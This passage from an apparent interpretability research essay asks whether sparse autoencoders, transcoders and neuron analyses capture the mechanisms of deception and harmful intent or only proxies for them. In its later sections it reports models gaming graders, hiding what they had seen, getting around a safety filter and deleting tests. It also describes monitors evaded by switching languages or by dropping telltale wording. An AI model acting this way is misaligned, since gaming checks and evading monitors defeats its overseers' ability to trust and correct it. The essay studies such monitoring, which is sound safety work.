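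End-to-end training works best against inert proxies, such as the latent that tracked how many expressions a sequence still needed but had no effect on what the model wrote. In the running example, p is not inert, because it changes the wording, and the loss covers all of the model's predictions. Suppose a deceptive answer has 40 tokens, of which p affects four ("to be perfectly honest") and m affects one, a false date. If each of these tokens contributes equally to the KL divergence, leaving out p raises the loss four times as much as leaving out m.

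### Weighting errors by gradients

A gradient-weighted loss would keep the squared error but give more weight to errors that affect the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests a suitable weighting. It estimates the KL divergence that a small change Δh in the activation will cause as

½ Δhᵀ G Δh

where G, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction. In 303 ablations of latents in Pythia-410M, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured effect, compared with 0.896 for the size of the latent's activation. The experiment used the estimate to predict the effects of ablations in an existing SAE, so it doesn't show what an SAE trained on it would learn.

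We can work out what such a loss would favour. If an error along a direction has weight g, a latent for a feature of size a lowers the loss by

½g(a − λ/g)²

when a is larger than λ/g. In an earlier example, p had size 3, m had size 1 and λ was 0.5, so with equal weights a latent for p was worth 3.125 and one for m only 0.125. If the output is 20 times as sensitive to m, so that g is 20 for m and 1 for p, the latent for m is worth 9.5. The mechanism now wins on each token by about three to one, but it still loses overall if p occurs more than three times as often. The weighting corrects for a mechanism that is small, but not for one that is rare.

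*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains the last layer's latents to reproduce the model's output, then works backwards, training each earlier layer's latents to predict the code of the layer after it. The loss therefore does not penalise latents for leaving out anything the next layer's encoder ignores. Across eight models, latents in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than those of comparable methods, and training took well under half as long as end-to-end training.

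The objective rewards this correspondence, so Kaneko and colleagues treat their steering and ablation experiments as the main independent evidence. They also point out that a latent's disappearance under the tighter sparsity limit doesn't prove it was irrelevant to the output. A mistake in a later layer's dictionary could spread to earlier layers, because that layer's code becomes the target for the layer before it.

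### Rewarding predictable interventions

After finding latents with no effect on the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the loss that covers interventions directly. They take two tokens from the same sequence that have similar codes, blend the codes, and pass the result through the rest of the network. The term penalises any difference between the resulting output and the same blend of the two tokens' outputs. If the blend is 40% of the first code and 60% of the second, the model's score for each possible next token should be 40% of the first token's score plus 60% of the second's.

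In the simplified English, this worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs but no other parts of speech. Only nouns can follow adjectives, and raising the new latent for adjectives now changed the mix of words in the generated text as expected. But sentences quickly became ungrammatical once the intervention had a substantial effect. The method found no such latents in the languages of brackets and arithmetic.

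This is because the new term rewards directions whose effects on the output are linear. The words that can follow an adjective are always the same, but those that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs its attention layers to determine. The same bias would count against m. Suppose later layers give a false answer whenever m is above 0.5. At a strength of 0.4, the answer is true, but the loss rewards making 40% of the change towards a false one. The direction for reassuring wording, by contrast, might raise the score for "honestly" in proportion to its strength, which would satisfy the loss perfectly.

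### Can a transcoder imitate a layer by the wrong method?

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. A strong input direction that the block ignores therefore doesn't help the transcoder predict the output. Researchers adopted transcoders mainly because they make it easier to trace how one latent affects another through the block.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that using transcoders instead of SAEs creates a new risk. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so a poor choice of directions may make the computation hard to follow but doesn't misstate it. A transcoder is meant to show how the block computes its output from its input, but it can produce the same output by a different method. The two methods may give matching outputs on the training text and different outputs elsewhere.

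Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most coordinates of each input are zero, and the others lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned nearly the same neurons as the layer it imitates. Olah then made a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a latent that responds to this input and produces the whole output by itself, although the layer has no such neuron.

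Sparsity favours the memorising latent because the correct method needs three active latents on the repeated input, while the memorising latent needs only itself. To benefit, the transcoder must also keep the latents for the three separate coordinates off on that input. In an exaggerated example, one latent, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes to all three outputs, and the latent for the first coordinate becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with similar changes to the other two.

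| First three inputs | Correct output | Latents needed | Transcoder's output | Latents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The last row is completely wrong, but inputs like it are so rare in training that they add little to the average loss. As in feature absorption, the general latents do not activate on a special case. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point is repeated and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

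If a language model has memorised a passage, a latent for that passage is correct. But a transcoder can also memorise a passage that the model did not. For example, if one stock lie appeared thousands of times in the training text, the transcoder might learn a latent for that whole lie, even if the model produced it with the same m as every other lie.

### Matching the layer's derivatives

The two methods give the same output on the repeated input but react differently when the input changes a little. In the true layer, raising x₁ raises only the first output. In the exaggerated transcoder, it raises all three. The Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input, records the difference:

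| | True layer | | | Transcoder | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss. Here the squared difference is 6, because six entries are wrong by 1, while the reconstruction error is zero. Whole Jacobians would take far too much computation for a real model, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average up to a constant. In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly tilted.

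However, the transcoder can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to a penalty on latent values. For example, at x = 1, a latent computing ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a value of only 0.01 but a slope of 100. Olah used a penalty that levels off for large values, and so comes closer to counting active latents, which reduces the advantage of using such a latent.

Matching the network's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are side effects. A transcoder that copied all ten would reproduce the interference as well as the mechanism. Olah presents the study as preliminary and has low confidence in its claims. The study covers only a layer whose correct solution is known.

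### Skipping the middle step

An ordinary transcoder has to predict the real activations after every block, which limits how far its method can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom because a latent that reads one layer's input can write to the outputs of all later layers. Researchers designed CLTs this way so that when several layers build up the same feature, as sometimes happens, a single latent can represent it once.

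*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows how this freedom can produce an unfaithful circuit, using a toy model whose true circuit is known. The model takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer tests each pair, and a single neuron in its second layer fires if both tests succeed. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly with eight first-layer latents that act as a lookup table, and used no second-layer latents. Four of the eight activate on the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and write that answer directly into the second layer's output.

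Cutting the connection between the two layers stops the model from producing the right answer, but someone reading the CLT would conclude that the second layer computes nothing itself.

The penalty favours this shortcut. In the usual CLT loss, the penalty on a latent depends on the length of all its output vectors joined into one vector. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √2 (about 1.41), while two latents that each write one of those vectors have a total penalty of 2. For nine layers, the penalties are 3 and 9. The combined direction q had a lower penalty than m and p for the same reason, but here the latent merges steps of a computation.

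In the running example, suppose a prompt tells the model to hide a fault, the model forms an intention to mislead in a middle layer, and later layers turn that intention into a false answer. A CLT could connect the instruction directly to the answer. Its circuit would then include a cause in the text but leave out m, the direction the network uses.

In language models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the correct circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had over three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. The two methods also differed on how Gemma 2 2B continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The CLT suggested pure memorisation, while the ordinary transcoders included a more general circuit for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering that circuit's latents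 also changed the verb form in an invented licence, which favours the ordinary transcoders, but only for this one example.

Researchers who discussed the result disagreed about how much the missing step matters. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. For a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = −1, for example, the original network outputs 0.5, and training doesn't force the CLT to match it. The opposing view is that two methods can give the same output on every input and still compute it differently. For someone who wants to remove deception, the steps matter even if the predictions are perfect, because an intervention has to act on one of those steps.

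The most direct fix would penalise each layer's output vector separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs a penalty of 9. Another researcher tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

### Choosing data in which m changes without p

More text of the same kind has limited value. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an SAE can reconstruct activations and score well on downstream tests with much less data than large projects currently use. More data kept making the features more reproducible, but if the data favour a mixture of m and p, a larger sample may only make that mixture more reproducible.

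Sparse shift autoencoders (Joshi et al., 2025) use pairs of texts instead. They encode the difference between the two texts' activations, x′ − x, so everything the texts have in common cancels out. Nobody has to label which concepts changed, and several may change at once.

The accompanying identifiability claim is that the sparsest code recovers the true directions, up to order and scale, if the pairs are varied enough. For any two concepts, some pairs must change one but not the other, and the sizes of the changes must vary. Pairs that change only one of the two concepts can be rare. Suppose that the dictionary has two directions and that, of 1,000 pairs, 900 change both m and p by varying amounts, 50 change only m and 50 change only p.

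| Dictionary | 900 pairs that change both | 50 that change m | 50 that change p | Latents used in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and p | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1,900 |
| m and q | 2 each | 1 each | 2 each | 1,950 |
| q and r | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each | 2,000 |

The true dictionary is the sparsest, even though 90% of the pairs change both concepts. This fits the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, in which the design worked well until the correlation between concepts reached 1, when no pair can change one concept alone. If m and p changed by equal amounts in all 900 pairs that change both, those pairs would lie along q and need only one latent each. The dictionary of m and q would then be the sparsest, using 1,050 latents in total.

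The argument also depends on counting latents. If training instead penalises the sum of absolute values, and the changes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total penalty is 950 for m and p but only about 919 for the rotated dictionary's q and r. The theoretical guarantee therefore doesn't automatically carry over to training.

Suitable pairs are also hard to collect. If a researcher pairs deceptive answers with honest ones at random, and reassuring wording appears in 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, about 90% of the pairs change both m and p. Only deliberate writing or editing would give many pairs in which the model lies without changing its tone. Even then, something the researcher hadn't thought of, such as answer length, might change whenever m does, and the method would merge it with m. As with data from several environments, the choice of what to vary supplies information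 that ordinary text lacks. But a difference between activations shows only what changed, so later layers may not use even a direction that the method recovers perfectly.

### Decomposing the weights

A more radical approach decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations. The aim is to write a layer's weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. An input direction that has no effect on the layer's output can't appear in such a part, however strong it is in the activations.

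The weights alone don't settle how to divide the matrix, though. Suppose a layer copies everything in the plane of m and p and ignores the rest. Its matrix is

mmᵀ + ppᵀ = qqᵀ + rrᵀ

where q and r are the rotated directions used earlier. Both sums give the same matrix exactly. To choose between them, a method must look at which parts each input needs, and if m and p usually occur together, a preference for few active parts can favour q once again.

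Researchers can also train a model to be simple from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Pruning such a model for a simple task leaves a small circuit whose parts often correspond to natural concepts. But sparser weights make the model less capable, and the method doesn't explain existing models.

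Small circuits can mislead here too. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results, then gives four lines of evidence that pruning produces circuits that differ from what the model does. It warns against judging a circuit only by its size and task performance.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers can avoid decomposition altogether by studying neurons. A neuron in an MLP block is part of the network, so it can't be an artefact of the loss used to train a second model. It adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can switch it off without introducing any reconstruction error.

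Cammarata thinks the field misread early evidence, including a well-known case in an image model. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He also attributes many apparently unrelated responses to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but this figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

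*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy.

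The number of neurons involved is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens between blocks. These results are consistent with the claim that each neuron has a readable function, but someone looking for deception has to choose among a great many neurons.

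### Does the proxy problem disappear?

Working with neurons avoids failures of SAE training, such as hedging and absorption. The researcher still has to choose among the neurons, and this choice can be harder if no single neuron corresponds to m. Suppose 50 neurons each add 0.02 to m, and one neuron adds the whole of p. Removing any one of the 50 lowers m by only 2%, so the answer stays false and the neuron looks irrelevant. Removing the neuron for p visibly changes the text. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

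They also give an example of a misleading label. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text is about password cracking, because of the tool John the Ripper, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so a researcher who searched such descriptions could misjudge the neuron's function, even though its output is clear.

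*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chooses neurons by what they write as well as by what activates them. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Knowing both the contexts that activate a latent and the words it promotes may still not be enough to identify its role. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two CLT latents that are active on the word "green" in similar contexts and that both promote words for green. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The one that changes the answer connects to later latents for naming colours, and the other connects to later latents for the numerical colour codes used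 in web pages.

To test whether such connections help in general, the Anthropic researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike. Only one latent in each group affected the answer to a given prompt, and a language model ranked the latents by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446 when it saw only the activating texts and promoted words, and 0.355 when it also saw the later connections. The gain is modest, and the test was small and used only groups that contained a right answer.

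Suppressing the latent did nothing for the grass question, but when the researchers asked for the numerical code for green, suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. A direction can therefore be a mechanism for one behaviour and a proxy for another, so no objective or dataset can sort directions into mechanisms and proxies until someone has specified the behaviour.

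## What does this mean for finding features that matter for safety?

Safety researchers often look for the mechanisms behind deception, harmful intent or a model's awareness that someone is testing it, which are hard cases for an SAE. These behaviours are rare in training text, so a latent for them barely lowers the loss. They usually come with distinctive wording, such as violent vocabulary in harmful requests, and that wording is common enough elsewhere to get its own latents. Researchers also have few real examples, so they often write their own or have a language model write them, and examples from one source tend to share phrasing.

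### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose a model deceives the user in 1 of every 10,000 responses, and a latent activates on 99% of the deceptive responses and 1% of the others. In a million responses, it activates on 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and on 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the responses it activates on are deceptive.

Base rates also change the comparison between p and m. On the balanced set of 2,000 answers used earlier, the latent for p sorted more answers correctly. The table applies the same error rates to a million responses, 100 of which are lies.

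| Latent | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of lies, 1% of others | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| p (95% of lies, 5% of others) | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| m (85% of lies, none of the others) | 85 | 0 | 100% |

The latent for m now looks far better because honest answers outnumber lies by 9,999 to 1 and false alarms matter much more than misses. This advantage doesn't show up on a balanced test set.

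However, the zero for m comes from only 1,000 honest answers. If a detector raises no false alarms in n honest answers, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.3% here. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms per million responses, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be for actual lies. To show that false alarms are no more common than lies, we would need about 30,000 honest responses with no false alarms.

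A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If each has the 99% and 1% rates, they both flag the same 98 or so lies and 100 honest answers, so about half of the answers flagged by both are lies. Two latents that respond to the same reassuring phrases produce the same false alarms, so combining them helps little.

### Detecting harmful intent when the wording changes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether SAE latents can detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They combined harmful requests and ordinary instructions from several datasets. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The final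 test used datasets, jailbreaks and alterations of harmless prompts that were absent from the training data.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations detected harmful prompts with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

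Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few real concepts should have less room to pick up accidental cues. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses, or that the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. The dictionary may also represent the cues as well as it represents the real concepts, in which case making a probe sparse does not favor the concepts. They suspect a mixture of these explanations.

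The SAE's reconstruction had lost some information. On familiar prompts, a probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that almost nothing was missing. Exposing a detector that relied on wording therefore required testing on the held-out disguises.

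Even the ordinary probe would have trouble with rare cases. An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of harmless prompts score above a given harmful one. If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, that is about 1,000 harmless prompts.

In an online discussion of the study, Marks, who worked on the profession classifier described earlier, objected that the test is weak evidence about SAEs, because even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it still counts against SAEs.

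The test also used people's definition of harmful intent, not the model's, so a prompt kept its "harmful" label even if a jailbreak worked and the model complied. A direction that matches the labels perfectly may therefore not be the one that makes the model refuse. Another commenter suggested using the latents to predict the model's own behaviour, which would be closer to a test for m.

After this study and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's turn towards methods it can test on concrete safety tasks.

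### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then checked whether adding an SAE probe to the choices improved the result on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but adding it to the choices slightly lowered the average test score.

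They then tested conditions closer to those of safety work, with as few as two training examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels, or test text of a different kind from the training text. SAE probes gave no improvement on average under any of these conditions. But the rarer class always made up at least 5% of the data, which is 500 times as common as 1 in 10,000, so the experiment doesn't cover the rarest behaviours.

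Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent for the phrase "living room" that looks much like a proxy. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for every English example, so only the translation revealed that the latent responded to the English phrase rather than the idea. A user could evade a safety monitor with the same flaw by switching languages.

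A better baseline also removed some of the apparent advantages of SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents over all the tokens in a prompt, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use all the tokens too.

SAEs did have an advantage when labels were wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text classified the sentences that people had mislabelled more accurately than an ordinary probe did. The SAE was trained without the labels, so it could not learn their errors. This could be useful for detecting deception, which is hard to label reliably.

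### Latents labelled "deception"

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares lie-detection probes on SAE latents with probes on ordinary activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The probes on latents mostly scored the same or slightly lower. The main exception was a setting that combined pressure to lie with potential harm, where the latents helped some probes separate deception from other safety-related signals.

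An auditor who has no labelled lies may instead search the latents' automated descriptions for words such as "deception". *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested this with a game in which a model secretly leads one faction and can win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, most latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies, though one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably.

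DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. Neither raising nor lowering any of them stopped the model from lying, although lowering a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The study was small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and lying in a game may differ from the kinds of lying in the texts that the labels were based on. The result is evidence against trusting the labels, but it doesn't show that the model had no direction for deception.

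In a second experiment, they gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and looked for latents that differed between responses that made the trade and those that refused. They suggest that these latents capture ethical decision-making. But the leading ones had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns", which would fit any response containing an order to trade. Comparing illegal trades with legal ones in the same format would show whether the latents track more than the presence of an order.

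### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the behaviour themselves. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked auditors to find it. Since the researchers knew the objective, they could recognise a wrong answer even if the latents that led to it looked convincing.

SAE-based methods at first seemed the best tools for this task. But Marks, who worked on the audit, later noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative because the training data were easier to understand than expected. Deleting gendered words also worked well on the profession classifier, which had been one of the best cases for SAEs. The audit's success shows that the auditors identified the objective, but not that they needed an SAE or that the latents they followed produced the behaviour.

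Marks still sees a role for interpretability where data can't separate two mechanisms. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs and a model that repeats people's beliefs back to them give the same answers whenever those beliefs agree. If an SAE had separate latents for the two mechanisms, someone could tell them apart by inspecting the latents, without examples in which the beliefs differ. Another participant doubted that data would often fail to separate the mechanisms if people put enough effort into creating such examples.

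### Persona features in emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million latents.

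They measured how much each latent's activation rose after the harmful training, averaged over 44 test prompts and nine misaligned models. They took 1,000 latents with large increases, steered the original model with each, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of these ten directions made the original model more misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models less misaligned.

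Steering changed the ranking considerably. The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", had only the tenth-largest increase in activation. The rest of the ten most effective latents ranked between 31st and 573rd. Selecting the ten latents with the largest increases would have found the toxic persona but missed the other nine. A follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), acknowledges that the latents whose activations change most need not cause the behaviour.

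Subtraction is the more informative half of the test, because it shows an effect in models that were already misbehaving. But subtraction can do more than remove a direction. If the direction is present at strength 2 and the researcher subtracts 5, its strength becomes −3, which may have its own effect.

The choice of steering strength also matters, because choosing the most favourable strength will make some irrelevant directions look effective by chance. A fair comparison would choose the strength for random directions in the same way. Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies a similar rule to four open models, choosing the strength that gives the most misalignment within that limit. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do show the typical range of effects for random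 latents.

Their follow-up also ranks latents by their estimated effect on the model's answers instead of by activation. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. They used gradients, as Guo and colleagues later did, to estimate how much the probability of each answer would fall if a latent's direction returned to its average level. For example, a latent that is 5 units above its average and raises the log-probability of the misaligned answer by 0.01 per unit scores 0.05. One that is 2 units above its average and raises it by 0.3 per unit scores 0.6, so it ranks higher. The top 100 latents by this score included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation.

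This score rules out latents with no effect on the answer, but it doesn't rule out p, because p affects the answer's wording. Steering the model and then grading its new answers is a better test, provided the grader judges their content rather than their wording.

That condition matters for the most effective latent in the follow-up, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and, in a separate experiment, increased undesirable agreement with users by 40%. The texts that activated it most were long political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric. A language model graded the answers, so some of the effect could come from tone. Rewriting the steered answers in neutral language and grading them again would help separate tone from harmful content.

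A search only for "toxic" latents that have become active in a misaligned model can also miss helpful latents that have become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that one latent linked to giving explanations and advice lost more activation than any other in the misaligned models. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1%, a stronger effect than any other latent had.

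### Early warning or false alarm?

The change in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, whereas the tests didn't detect misalignment until 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. But the models at 5% scored zero for misalignment on their tests, so by that standard the warnings were false. The latent might have responded to the bad advice in the data without any broader change in the model. Another case supports the early-warning interpretation. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

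Wang and colleagues also say this was an easy audit. They already knew the behaviour and had prompts that produced it, and a grader could easily recognise it. The harmful training was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest in the model. An audit for a deceptive habit that emerged during months of general training would have none of these advantages.

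### What do the 2026 system cards report?

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. Anthropic listed SAE features among the practical tools it tried in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives a much fuller account.

For that model, Anthropic used contrasting pairs of texts to find latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and awareness of being evaluated. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. An automated process sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

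With a threshold at the top 1%, each latent will flag about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts that resemble the reference set. Most flags for a rare behaviour will therefore be false, so the sorting and review are essential. The process did find real problems. In one case, a latent for "strategic manipulation" activated while the model was searching a computer's files for the criteria that would decide its score.

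Another case is closer to a controlled comparison. The model had instructions not to read certain records, but it accidentally made a search too broad and saw the answer to its task. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating and privileged information activated strongly, and the model then hid what it had seen. The subject matter didn't change, so it alone can't explain the difference. But this is one transcript, and cheating may have become a likely topic once the answer was visible.

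In one transcript where the model was searching for login credentials, steering a latent for "unsafe and risky code" in either direction reduced the searching. When the latent was strengthened, the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening it led the model to continue by ordinary means because it no longer considered searching for credentials. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its wrongness. An auditor who expected strengthening a mechanism to increase the behaviour would have rejected this latent after a single test, although later layers clearly use its direction.

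Anthropic, which ran these experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview, also cautions against reading too much into the latents' names. When the model worked around a safety filter, latents for policy violation and secrecy were active. Anthropic concluded that they tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. It also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

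Awareness of being tested was harder to find. Anthropic built one detector from prompts with and without statements such as "this is a test". It was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. One possible reason is that the prompts only covered being told about a test, which is different from suspecting one without being told.

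To test whether this awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed three directions built from contrasting prompts and compared the effects with those of suppressing random directions. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped more with misuse. This is causal evidence, but the directions came from averages of activations, not from the SAE.

In one transcript, the model deleted a file of tests, and the verbalizer's output repeatedly mentioned a grader that might penalise the deletion. The SAE's latent for knowingly breaking rules activated, but researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. Verbalizer output can include false details, and Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent awareness affected what the model did. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports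 signs that the model is aware of breaking rules, and that it is sometimes aware of tests without saying so.

### Leads, monitors and claims of absence

A proxy can still be a good lead, since a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The latent was useless for detecting harmful intent, but it exposed a flaw in the data that would have misled the ordinary probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that separated AI-written from human text because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could find the same flaw with an ordinary probe, so the SAE was convenient but not necessary.

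A monitor has to keep working after people stop checking each result. Suppose a latent for reassuring wording (p) detects 95% of lies because 95% of them contain such wording. If a new version of the model reassures the user in only 10% of its lies, the detection rate falls to about 10%. The monitor also raises fewer alarms, which could make it look as if the model lies less.

Training against a monitor that detects wording associated with lying could teach the model to drop the wording and continue lying. Anthropic says that it sometimes fixed training problems it had found using its latents, but never used the latents' activations directly as a training signal. If the monitor instead detected m, the direction that produces the lies, the model would find it harder to avoid the penalty without changing its answers, although it might learn to produce the same lies through another direction.

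The weakest use of an SAE is to claim that a model lacks a trait because nobody has found a latent for it. The trait may be too rare to have a latent, narrower latents may have absorbed it, or its latent may have the wrong label. In the Mythos Preview case, researchers had other evidence of the trait, so they doubted the SAE. Without the verbalizer, the missing latent might have reassured them.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden trait, and a search would find a convincing latent for it 30% of the time if the trait exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the trait falls only to about 7%. If the search would succeed 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 0.6%. Researchers can estimate the success rate by auditing models with planted objectives, but a deliberately planted trait may be much easier to find than one that arose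 by itself.
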